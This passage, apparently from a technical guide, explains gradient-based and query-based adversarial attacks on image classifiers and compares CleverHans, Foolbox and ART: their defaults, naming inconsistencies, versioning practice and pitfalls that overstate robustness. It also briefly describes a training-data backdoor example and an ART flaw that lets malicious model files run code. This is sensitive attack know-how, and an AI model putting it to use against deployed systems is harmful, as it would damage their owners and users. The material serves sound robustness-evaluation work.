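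Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓL(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

The running total g starts at zero. The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ at 0 the attack is the same as BIM, and with μ at 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Transfer worked best with μ near 1. For T steps the step size is ε/T, so the total change to the image cannot exceed the budget ε. MI-FGSM still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its examples fooled Inception v4 48.8 per cent of the time.

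Dong and colleagues found that momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, and they argue that this helps the attack get past quirks of the source model. They also suggest that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may help transfer by itself. The two explanations are hard to separate. Momentum still did better when they limited the L2 norm instead, but even then, T steps of size ε/T use the full budget only if they all point the same way.

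Momentum can also delay a necessary change of direction. In the two-input example, five MI-FGSM steps of 0.12 with μ = 1 end with a score of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for BIM, because the accumulated gradient keeps x₁ moving the wrong way for a second step.

The attack works better when it uses several source models at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and attacked the average. Examples built on three ordinary networks fooled a held-out network, Inception v3, 87.9 per cent of the time. When they held out networks trained with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, the rate was between 23.3 and 40.3 per cent. They won both attack contests at NIPS 2017 with this method.

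### The smallest change by optimisation: L-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner and elastic net

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had started from the minimum-norm question. For a target label t, they wanted to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

An optimiser cannot easily use the condition on the label, because the label stays the same under most small changes and then flips all at once. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

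c · |δ| + L(x + δ, t)

for many values of c. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The version they used also respects upper and lower limits on each variable. Their text says that they searched for the minimum c that produced the target label. This seems to be the wrong way round, since c multiplies the size of the change, and a small c makes large changes cheap. The smallest successful change should come from the largest c that still works.

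The method found adversarial examples for every sample on every network tested. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel (as a root mean square), less than two grey levels out of 255. The penalty method would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is only an upper bound on the smallest change. The search is also slow, which Goodfellow and colleagues give as the reason adversarial training was impractical before FGSM.

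Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of trading distance against misclassification but changed nearly every part of it. They wanted to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and

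f(x′) = max( the highest logit among labels other than t − the logit of t, −κ )

Here f is a penalty, not the classifier. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, f is 3. It falls to 0 when the two are level. With κ at 0, widening the target's lead beyond that point doesn't lower f, so the optimiser only works on shrinking the change. A higher κ requires a more confident mistake, which Carlini and Wagner used to make examples that transfer to another model. The optimiser adjusts w, which can take any value, and the tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Because c now multiplies the misclassification term, the attack searches for the smallest c that works.

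The choice of f matters because the same c has to work throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a probability-based loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A c large enough to start the search is then far too large later, so the optimiser gives almost no weight to distance. In a test with random target labels, the logit version always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 3.47, while three probability-based versions succeeded only 44 to 55 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy, the loss in the L-BFGS attack, also always succeeded but needed an average change of 4.35. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven objectives they tried, but their own table does not support this.

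The attack found an adversarial example for every image on the distilled networks, which made it a standard test for new defences. It takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image, although 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result. Papernot and colleagues suggest fixing c to save time, but the attack may then change the image more than necessary. Rounding to 8 bits can undo the attack's small changes, so Carlini and Wagner rounded the result and, where necessary, altered one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

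The elastic-net method (EAD), which Chen and colleagues introduced, adds a second penalty on the size of the change. As Papernot and colleagues describe it, the attack keeps the Carlini-Wagner loss and uses a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms, which amounts to minimising

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β · ‖δ‖₁

After each gradient step, EAD sets changes smaller than β to zero and shrinks the others by β. If β is 0.01, a change of 0.004 to a pixel becomes 0, and a change of 0.03 becomes 0.02. This concentrates the change on fewer pixels. When β is 0, the problem is the same as in the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. EAD has the same parameters as that attack, plus β and a rule for choosing the best example, by either the L1 norm or the mixture of L1 and L2. Two people who choose different settings can therefore run EAD on the same model and keep different examples.

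### JSMA and DeepFool

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to alter as few pixels as possible, so it belongs to the L0 norm. Papernot and five co-authors introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. From it the attack gives each pixel i a saliency score for the target label t:

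S(i) = (∂fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ over j≠t of ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

Here fⱼ is the model's output for label j. The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. The attack increases the pixel with the highest score, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a cap. A second map identifies pixels to decrease.

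*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) explains that these conditions are too strict for single pixels in practice, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores them as a pair. Suppose that raising pixel p changes the target's output at a rate of 0.5 and the sum of the other outputs at a rate of 0.1, while the rates for pixel q are 0.2 and −0.6. Alone, p scores zero because it raises that sum, and q scores 0.12. Together they have rates of 0.7 and −0.5 and score 0.35, so the attack can use p as part of the pair.

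JSMA searches all pairs of pixels, which takes far more computation on larger images. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but a 299 by 299 colour image, the size Inception v3 takes, has about 36 billion pairs of input values. JSMA is also greedy, because it picks the best pair at each step and never looks for a smaller set that might have the same effect. Carlini and Wagner describe their own L0 attack as the first published attack to cause targeted mistakes on ImageNet. It runs their L2 attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixels that contribute least.

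DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, is untargeted and usually measures distance in L2. It treats the network as linear around the current point, which makes the distance to each rival label easy to calculate:

distance to label k ≈ (score of the current label − score of k) / ‖difference between the two gradients‖₂

DeepFool estimates the boundaries between labels by treating the network as linear, then moves the input straight to the nearest one. Since the network is not linear, the label may not have changed, and the attack then repeats the calculation from the new point. A few rounds are often enough, although each round needs a gradient for every label under consideration. Carlini and Wagner judged DeepFool's examples closer to the original inputs than those of the L-BFGS attack.

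DeepFool does not always find the closest adversarial example, as the two-input model shows when the budget is removed. From (0.5, −0.1), the first step goes to about (0.29, 0.96), where the score is 0.22, and the second to about (0.50, 1.02), where the score is just below zero. The total change has an L2 norm of 1.12, but the nearest point on the boundary, at about (0.90, 0.55), is only 0.77 away. DeepFool misses it because each step moves toward the boundary nearest the current point, without regard to the original input.

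FAB, a later attack introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), corrects for this by pulling each step back towards the original input. The paper describes FAB with the pull set to zero as an improved version of DeepFool. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, this version found adversarial examples less effectively than FAB with the pull.

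### Attacks without gradients

A defence may contain steps that have no useful gradient, and a query attacker cannot compute gradients in any case. The attack named after simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues introduced, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It picks a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss a small distance h away in both directions, and computes

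estimate = v · [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

It averages many such estimates and then takes a step, staying within epsilon.

At the start of the two-input example, the true gradient of the score is (0.1, −0.5). The direction (1, 1) gives an estimate of (−0.4, −0.4), which has the wrong sign for x₁, and the direction (1, −1) gives (0.6, −0.6). Their average equals the true gradient. Two directions are enough for two inputs, but an image has thousands of inputs, so the attack needs many samples to reduce the noise. Each sample requires two evaluations of the model. An SPSA run with too few samples can therefore fail on a model that has many adversarial examples. SPSA also needs scores or probabilities, because the label alone rarely changes over such a small distance.

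The Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step it tries a small random sideways move followed by a small move inwards, and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. The image moves along the model's decision boundary as its L2 distance from the original shrinks. The attack usually takes many thousands of queries per image to find a small change. If it stops early, the change it finds is too large, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

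Rauber and colleagues write in the Foolbox report that their own Boundary Attack finds changes as small as the best gradient-based attacks do, but they give no figures to support the comparison.

### One name, several procedures

Many of these attacks have more than one name:

| Attack | Other names |
|---|---|
| BIM | I-FGSM (Dong and colleagues), "iter. basic" (Kurakin and colleagues), FGSMᵏ (Mądry and colleagues), Iterative Gradient Sign Attack (Foolbox) |
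| PGD | MadryEtAl (CleverHans), Madry et al.'s attack (the NIPS 2017 contest report) |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum Iterative Method, or MIM (CleverHans) |

In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues call the name PGD "somewhat confusing". Projected gradient descent is a much older, general optimisation method, and BIM also follows the gradient and projects the result. The PGD attack differs from BIM only in its random start, so *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the report on IBM's library, treats BIM as a special case of PGD without random initialisation. Kurakin and colleagues' original BIM raises the loss on the true label, and they presented aiming for the least likely label as a separate method. The toolbox report wrongly describes that method as the original BIM.

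Using one name for different procedures is worse, and it can happen when a formula changes as papers copy it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) both print BIM with epsilon as the step size, where Kurakin and colleagues have α. With steps as large as the budget, each pixel can only be at its original value or at one of the two extremes. In the two-input example, such an attack jumps from (0.5, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.5), then back to the start, and repeats this forever with a score of 0.55. Carlini and Wagner's summary of BIM wrongly clips each step instead of the running total. Each step is already smaller than epsilon, so the clipping does nothing and the total change can exceed the budget.

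A name may also mean a procedure with particular settings. "PGD" can mean one run or the best of 20, and with 40-step runs on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the two gave accuracies 2.8 percentage points apart. Carlini and Wagner described running their attack from several random points near the original image, and FAB has the same option, but *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks down into interchangeable parts, later called the random restart unique to PGD. In Mądry and colleagues' results, "CW" means PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, which works within a fixed budget and does not search for the smallest change.

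JSMA's creators told Carlini and Wagner that the attack had used logits on ordinary networks but softmax probabilities on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner named the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. Distillation had looked like a strong defense because it was tested with JSMA-F.

Finally, the meaning of an attack's name can depend on a library's implementation. For JSMA, the CleverHans report gives the formula for single features but notes that the code selects pairs, while the Foolbox report describes changing one feature at a time. In CleverHans, each call to MadryEtAl performs one run, and turning off the random start makes it BIM. In Foolbox's iterative attacks, epsilon is the step size, which the library tunes itself, whereas in CleverHans it is the total budget. CleverHans also includes feature adversaries, an attack that makes an image resemble a different image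 in the network's internal layers. The report says that the attack uses L-BFGS, but the class is called FastFeatureAdversaries and takes a step size and a number of steps, which suggests an iterative gradient method instead.

### What each library offered

The CleverHans 2.1 report describes 11 attacks and the Foolbox report of 2017–18 describes 20. They have five methods in common:

| In both | Only in CleverHans 2.1 | Only in Foolbox |
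|---|---|---|
| FGSM | PGD with a random start | Gradient Attack and its iterative version |
| BIM | MI-FGSM | DeepFool for the L-infinity norm |
| L-BFGS | Carlini-Wagner (L2) | SLSQP, approximate L-BFGS |
| JSMA | Elastic net | Single Pixel, Local Search |
| DeepFool (L2) | Feature adversaries | Boundary Attack, Pointwise Attack |
| | SPSA | Three kinds of noise, blur, contrast reduction, precomputed images |

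CleverHans lists its attacks without grouping them, and only one of them, SPSA, works without gradients. Foolbox divides its attacks into three groups. Nine attacks are gradient-based, including SLSQP, which resembles the L-BFGS attack but uses an optimiser that accepts a constraint on the loss, so it does not have to search over penalty weights. Three are score-based. The Single Pixel attack turns one pixel at a time black or white, and Local Search looks for the pixels that most affect the probability of the correct label. Approximate L-BFGS estimates its gradients numerically, which is practical only for small inputs.

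The remaining eight are decision-based and need only the model's predicted label. Two of them, the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack (for the L0 norm), search for a small change that fools the particular model. Five add noise, blur the image or lower its contrast, and look for the smallest amount that causes a mistake. These five are a useful check, because a model that fails under light random noise is clearly not robust, but they don't use the model's weaknesses to choose the direction of the change. The last one tries images the user has prepared elsewhere, so it can be used to run transfer attacks.

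An evaluator can use the grouping to find which attacks a threat model allows, but not to judge how strong they are. Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible, but running every attack on their list would have left out PGD from random starts and the Carlini-Wagner attack. CleverHans included both, but had no attack for a target that returns only labels.

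## Choosing a library: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The two lists of attacks soon became more similar. Foolbox added PGD and MI-FGSM in June 2018 and a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack that October. The release notes are in *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, from the open-source project directory Ecosyste.ms, and the dates are in *recent updates for foolbox*, from the Python Package Index (PyPI). After these additions, the choice of library depended more on which models it could attack and what kind of result it returned.

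### CleverHans: attacks as part of a TensorFlow model

Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot started CleverHans in September 2016 and maintained it for its first years. They wrote about half of its 2,476 commits, according to Ecosyste.ms. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answers from people's faces. Similarly, a classifier can score well on a test set without having learned the intended task.

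The first version of the report, *cleverhans v0.1* (2016), describes standard implementations of both attacks and adversarial training, and the library's design suits adversarial training especially well. At that time, a TensorFlow program first described a calculation as a graph of operations, then ran the graph on data. A CleverHans attack adds its own operations to the graph. The user supplies a TensorFlow model, wrapped so that the attack can access its logits or probabilities, and sets parameters such as epsilon. FGSM then returns a tensor, which represents the altered images before TensorFlow has calculated them. The training program can feed this tensor directly back into the model and train on it.

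CleverHans attacks were at first tied to TensorFlow. Version 3.0.0 added partial support for PyTorch, and version 4.0.0 supports PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2. The maintainers keep a separate directory of code for each framework, so CleverHans 4 has three separate implementations of FGSM.

### Foolbox: one interface for many frameworks

Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, all at the University of Tübingen, released Foolbox in mid-2017. They presented it as an improvement on CleverHans because it worked with more frameworks, had more attacks and let users choose what counted as a successful attack.

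Rauber and colleagues divide an attack into a model, a criterion, a distance measure, an attack algorithm and the resulting perturbation, and Foolbox has a module for each. The user wraps the model in an interface for its framework and specifies the range of allowed pixel values. The wrapper provides predictions and gradients in a standard form, so the same attack code works on a TensorFlow or a PyTorch model. The user also supplies each input with its label, and either chooses a criterion and distance or keeps the defaults.

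A Foolbox attack tunes its own settings to find the smallest successful change to the input. Attacks with several settings tune only some of them, to save computation. Foolbox stores the original input, the label and the size of the smallest change found so far in an object. The user can pass this object to another attack, or pause a long attack and resume it later.

Early versions of Foolbox processed one input at a time, so they were a poor fit for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every step. Version 2.0.0, released in October 2019, could attack many inputs at once, and Rauber rewrote the library from scratch for version 3.0.0 in March 2020 to make it faster.

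The developers also added support for fixed budgets in version 1.5.0, released in September 2018. Users could set a threshold for the size of the change and stop an attack once it found one small enough. Someone who only wants accuracy at one epsilon can then skip the rest of the search.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: attacks beside defences

Maria-Irina Nicolae, Mathieu Sinn and colleagues at IBM Research built the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for researchers who test attacks and defences and for developers who have to secure a working product. The first release, in 2018, included attacks such as FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool, as well as feature squeezing, a defence that reduces the detail in an input before it reaches the model, according to the notes in *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox* by Safety, a company that checks Python packages for security problems. By version 1.0.0,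 ART listed 17 attacks, nine defences, detectors that try to spot adversarial inputs, and several robustness metrics.

An ART user wraps the model in a classifier object. Attacks that need only predictions can use almost any such object, even one built around an ordinary Python function, while white-box attacks also need methods that return gradients. The user supplies the range of allowed input values and can attach a list of defences. The object applies these defences when it computes predictions and backpropagates through them when it computes gradients, using an approximation where a defence has no usable derivative. Attacks therefore run against the defended model without extra code. Other wrappers estimate gradients from predictions, which simulates a query attack, or average gradients over random transformations of the input.

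*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* points out where the code departs from the original attacks, including its use of softmax probabilities in JSMA. Because these probabilities add up to 1, raising the target's probability lowers the sum of the others by the same amount, so the best pair of pixels is the two with the largest derivatives for the target. The program does not have to search all pairs, which makes the attack much faster on large images. But JSMA-F, which had made defensive distillation look strong, also used softmax probabilities on distilled networks. A researcher who tested a distilled network with ART's JSMA could overestimate its robustness in the same way.

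One of the metrics, CLEVER, estimates a distance within which no attack can succeed. It divides the lead of the current label's logit by an estimate of how fast that lead can shrink. If the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.3 can flip the label. But CLEVER estimates the maximum rate from random samples near the input, so the result isn't a guarantee.

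ART later covered threats other than adversarial examples. Version 0.3.0, which the developers announced at the Black Hat security conference, added a defence against poisoned training data, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. The defence splits the training examples that the network assigns to one label into two clusters, based on the activations in the network's last hidden layer. In IBM's example, one cluster of examples classified as 5s consists of 4s to which an attacker had added a small dot in the corner, so that the network would learn to classify any 4 with such a dot as a 5.

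The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added extraction and inference attacks after version 1.0.0. An extraction attack copies a model by querying it, and an inference attack recovers private information about the training data. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation's AI group in July 2020, although IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes IBM's team as still leading development. The toolbox's current documentation lists more than 50 entries just for attacks on a model's inputs. Some are versions of the same attack for different frameworks, and PGD has four entries.

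### One FGSM test in three libraries

The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, from the section on distances, can show what each library returns. An FGSM step of ε lowers its total by 3.5ε, and the answer is "yes" while the total stays positive. Suppose that four test inputs all have the true label "yes", that features run from 0 to 1, and that each feature has room to move:

| Total before the attack | Total after a step of 0.3 | Smallest step that flips the answer | Step found in ART's minimum mode |
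|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.63 | −0.42 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 | none up to 0.5 |

In CleverHans, the user sets epsilon to 0.3, gets back a tensor of four adversarial examples and runs the model on it. The model still classifies two of them correctly, so the user reports an accuracy of 50 per cent at an epsilon of 0.3.

In Foolbox, the user doesn't set epsilon. The attack finds the smallest step for each input, and the third column gives the resulting L-infinity distances, which have a median of 0.27. Foolbox returns only the altered inputs by default, so the user has to request the full object to get the distances.

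In ART the user sets epsilon and gets an array of four altered inputs. The user then runs the model on these inputs and calculates the model's accuracy, which is again 50 per cent.

Counting correct answers after an attack can overstate robust accuracy if the model made mistakes before the attack. If the user supplies no labels, ART's FGSM moves each input away from the model's own answer, right or wrong. The developers advise against supplying true labels because of "label leaking", in which a model learns to read the true label from the perturbation. Suppose a fifth input has the true label "yes" but a total of −0.1, so the classifier answers "no". The attack raises the total to 0.95 and corrects the mistake. The classifier then gets three of the five altered inputs right, or 60 per cent, but only two were classified correctly both before and after the attack. The user has to count every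 original mistake as an error to get the robust accuracy under this attack, which is 40 per cent.

On a linear model, the CleverHans result follows from the Foolbox distances, since two of the four are larger than 0.3. This does not always hold for a deep network, where an input may be misclassified at a step of 0.1 but classified correctly again at 0.3. CleverHans tries only the step of 0.3 and counts such an input as a survivor, while Foolbox finds the smaller step and records a misclassification at a distance of 0.1. Foolbox's FGSM is therefore the stronger attack when its search covers enough step sizes, but it needs more evaluations of the model.

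ART also has a minimum mode, which tries increasing step sizes up to a maximum. The last column of the table shows its results with an increment of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.5. The empirical robustness metric divides each change by the size of its input, then averages over the successful attacks only. Without the division, the average is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.23.

Because the metric leaves out failed attacks, a better defence can score worse. If someone improves the classifier so that the third input flips only at 0.55 and nothing else changes, the attack fails on that input too, and the score falls to 0.15. The ART report calls the metric equivalent to the average smallest change needed for a successful attack, which is misleading whenever some attacks fail. Anyone who reports the metric should also give the success rate.

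### What to report and when results stop being comparable

All three projects number their releases in the form major.minor.patch, as in 3.0.1, and ask authors to state the version. They differ in what else they ask for and in how they treat a fix that changes results:

| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version to report | Full number | Full number | Major and minor |
| Attack used | Yes | Yes | No |
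| Attack settings | All | Those changed from the default | No |
| Test inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Criterion and distance | No | Yes | No |
| A fix that changes results raises the | Major number | Minor number | No stated rule |

Foolbox's list is the most complete, but a reader needs the exact version to know the defaults. The CleverHans list improved slightly over time. The sample sentence in the CleverHans 1.0.0 documentation gives a model's accuracy as 71.3 per cent under FGSM with "eps of 0.3". The version 4.0.0 sentence gives the same accuracy and specifies a "max-norm" epsilon, but still omits the scale of the pixel values.

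CleverHans's maintainers ask authors to use the latest release or, when they compare a model with one from an earlier paper, the release used in that paper. The older release allows a direct comparison, but its attacks may be weaker. Authors who use the latest release get a better estimate of robustness but have to retest the earlier model. Both CleverHans and Foolbox later added collections of ready-made models, which make retesting easier.

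Papernot was preparing version 3.0.0 of CleverHans in November 2018, according to his message in the *cleverhans dev* Google Group. In the release notes, copied by Safety, the maintainers write that many attacks are now stronger and that nobody should compare results from 2.x with results from 3.x. Accuracies under attack measured with 2.x are therefore likely to be too high by the standard of 3.x, though the notes do not list which attacks changed or by how much.

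The CleverHans maintainers followed their versioning rule in the previous release, but perhaps not in version 3.0.1. Papernot and colleagues' rule required a new major version for any change that affected benchmark results. Version 3.0.1 fixed bugs in PGD's epsilon argument and in the threshold at which SPSA stops early, and either fix could change a benchmark result.

Foolbox's versioning rule allows a patch release only if it leaves benchmark results unchanged. The developers followed this rule for several important fixes by raising the minor version. Version 2.1.0 fixed what they called a serious bug in the Local Search attack, 2.3.0 corrected the settings of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 2.4.0 fixed a gradient error for PyTorch models that had affected DeepFool on batches of more than one input. But some patch releases clearly could change results. Version 3.3.1 contained a "serious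 bug fix" for the salt-and-pepper noise attack. Version 3.3.2, released in March 2022, added an attack called AdamPGD, which should have used the Adam optimiser (a method that adapts the step size for each input value) but did not until version 3.3.3, released 25 days later. If a paper reports AdamPGD results from "Foolbox 3.3", readers can't tell whether the attack used Adam.

ART's developers promise consistent benchmark results as long as the major and minor version numbers stay the same, but a patch can still change results. According to Safety's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, version 1.4.3 fixed a method for supplying batches of data from PyTorch or MXNet, which had always returned the first batch of the dataset. Anyone who trained or tested a model through this method had repeatedly used that one batch, and would probably get different results after the fix. Authors using any of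 the three libraries should therefore report all three parts of the version number.

### Libraries for other needs

Most of the other libraries filled gaps in what these three could attack. Borealis AI, a Canadian research laboratory, wrote AdverTorch for PyTorch users when CleverHans was still mainly a TensorFlow library. Hoki Kim released Torchattacks, also for PyTorch, in 2020. It takes a model and a batch of labelled images and returns altered images, so a user can add an attack to existing code in a few lines. AdvBox supported PaddlePaddle, which none of the three main libraries did.

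SecML covered classifiers other than deep networks, as ART did from version 1.0.0. The Cagliari laboratory now also publishes a PyTorch version, and release 1.3 was available by February 2026, according to PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library*.

Foolbox 3 and CleverHans 4 added native PyTorch support, which left less reason to use a separate PyTorch library. But by then many researchers had built their experiments on such libraries.

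### Which libraries people still maintain

By mid-2026 only ART had released a new version within the past year:

| Library | Latest release | Released |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | 24 July 2021 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4 | 4 March 2024 |
| ART | 1.20.1 | 7 July 2025 |

The date for CleverHans comes from *cleverhans*, a page by Snyk, a security company that rates how well software packages are maintained. Goodfellow and Papernot handed the library to the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto. According to Ecosyste.ms, the library's repository was last changed on 10 April 2024. The project's front page still describes the library as under continual development, which is no longer true.

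Foolbox passed from the Tübingen laboratory to individuals. The contact address listed on its releases changed to Rauber's own in February 2020 and to Roland Zimmermann's in April 2022. It has had one release since then, in March 2024.

ART is the most active of the three, but its development has slowed. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed version 1.20.1 as the latest in June 2026, and OpenTrain dated the last code change to 12 December 2025. The same pepy.tech page lists about 28,000 downloads in a month, compared with about 1,700 for CleverHans on Ecosyste.ms. These figures include automated downloads and cover different months, so they are only a rough guide to how much each library is used.

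ART also has a critical vulnerability in versions up to 1.20.1, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. A component that runs robustness tests on the Kubeflow platform loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file could run code on the evaluator's computer. This is especially dangerous for people who test models sent by strangers.

An abandoned library can still reproduce old results because its code no longer changes, but the software it depends on does. CleverHans's maintainers last listed Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 among the versions they tested it with, and both are now many releases old. Developers of an active library can also drop support for older models. ART's developers removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet in version 1.20.0, as NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records, although the documentation's front page still lists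 both. Retesting a TensorFlow 1 defence from 2018 with these tools requires converting the model or installing an old release, such as CleverHans 3.1.0, the last CleverHans release to support TensorFlow 1.

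## Setting parameters and checking the attack code

An exact version number lets a reader find the code behind a result. But the same code can give very different accuracies, because the user chooses the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the loss, the label to move away from and when to stop. A user who keeps the defaults relies on choices that the library's developers made without knowing which model would be attacked.

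### How much the settings matter

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) repeated the published tests of seven defences on 100 test inputs each, then repaired the attacks. Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, so Pintor and colleagues wanted to know whether routine checks would have caught the mistakes.

One defence combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Under PGD with a budget of 0.031, its robust accuracy was 48 per cent. The attack took ten steps of 0.003, which move an image by at most 0.030, so it could not reach the edge of the budget from the original image. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to zero.

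The loss can matter just as much. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. One was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other was the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which compares the true label's logit with its highest rival and divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten therefore leaves DLR unchanged. Robust accuracy under the two losses was:

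| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector of adversarial inputs | 3% | 68% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, another detector | 2% | 20% |

Distillation makes the network's probabilities so extreme that cross-entropy has no usable gradient. DLR avoids this problem because it is computed directly from the logits. But Deep Neural Rejection gives all classes nearly equal scores on inputs unlike its training data, which makes DLR's denominator tiny and weakens the attack, so an evaluator should try both losses.

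To catch attacks that stop too early, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest value that the attack's objective has reached so far and compute

D = (lowest value 10 steps before the end − lowest value at the end) / (total fall over the run)

If D is 1 per cent or more, the attack was still improving when it stopped. Suppose the lowest value falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps, including a fall from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten. D is then 0.2 / 4, or 5 per cent, so the attack needs more steps. In a ten-step run, D is 100 per cent whenever the attack makes any progress, so the check flags nearly every run that short.

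### Default settings

The defaults below come from the TensorFlow 1 code of CleverHans, the documentation of Foolbox 2.3.0 and 3.0.2, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*. The last row is from Cinà and colleagues.

| Library | Attack | Budget | Step size | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | FGSM | None | Grows until the label changes | |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | BIM | Found by search | Fixed fraction of the budget | 20 rounds of search |
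| Foolbox 3.0.2 | PGD (L2) | Set by the user | 0.025 times the budget | 50 steps, random start |
| CleverHans, TensorFlow 1 code | PGD | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 steps, random start |
| ART, current documentation | AutoAttack | 0.3 | 0.1 | Five attacks |
| Most libraries | Carlini-Wagner | None | | 10,000 steps per run, several runs |

If someone testing a CIFAR-10 model lowers the budget from 0.3 to the usual 8/255, the default steps in CleverHans and ART are too large. CleverHans stops with an error because the step exceeds the budget. ART's default step is more than three times the budget, so each step moves a pixel to one edge of its allowed range. Foolbox 3 avoids this because its default step shrinks with the budget.

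The pixel scale matters too. If pixels run from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.3 is less than a third of a grey level, and almost any model will look robust. HEART-library's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to the attack in an IBM testing library, tells users to match the pixel range to their data. CleverHans's PGD can push a black pixel below the valid minimum if the optional clipping is not used. The measured robust accuracy may then be too low because the attack is using invalid pixel values.

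A single call can also require much more computation in one library than in another. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, from the 2.3.0 documentation, describes a search that repeats the whole attack with different budgets, 20 times by default. The user can make each run stop at its first success, which saves time but prevents the run from finding an input that the model misclassifies with higher confidence.

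Defaults also change between releases. Foolbox 2.3.0 describes its PGD as having no random start, which makes it equivalent to BIM, while version 3.0.2 uses a random start by default. The default number of steps for DDN, an L2 attack that adjusts the direction and size of the change separately, was 10 in version 3.0.2 but is 100 in the latest Foolbox documentation.

ART's AutoAttack also runs a different set of attacks from the original AutoAttack suite. By default it runs PGD, APGD with each of the two losses, DeepFool and Square, which needs no gradients. The default set omits FAB, which the original suite includes. Researchers who report "AutoAttack" results should therefore state which version they used.

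### The true label or the model's own answer

An untargeted attack needs a label to move away from. Using the true label in adversarial training with a one-step attack can cause label leaking, which ART's developers warn about.

In the made-up digit classifier with 784 weights, FGSM with the true label moves every pixel of a 3 against the sign of its weight and every pixel of a 7 along it. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise the two patterns and infer the label from them. It then classifies attacked images correctly, and may even do better on them than on clean images. This doesn't make it robust, because a real attacker has no reason to add a pattern that reveals the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported the problem in their paper on adversarial training at scale.

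CleverHans avoids this in the same way as ART. If the user supplies no label, it uses the model's top label for the original image throughout the attack. This differs from using the true label only when the model misclassifies the original image. In that case, an attack based on the true label can reveal the right answer, while one based on the predicted label adds no information from outside the model.

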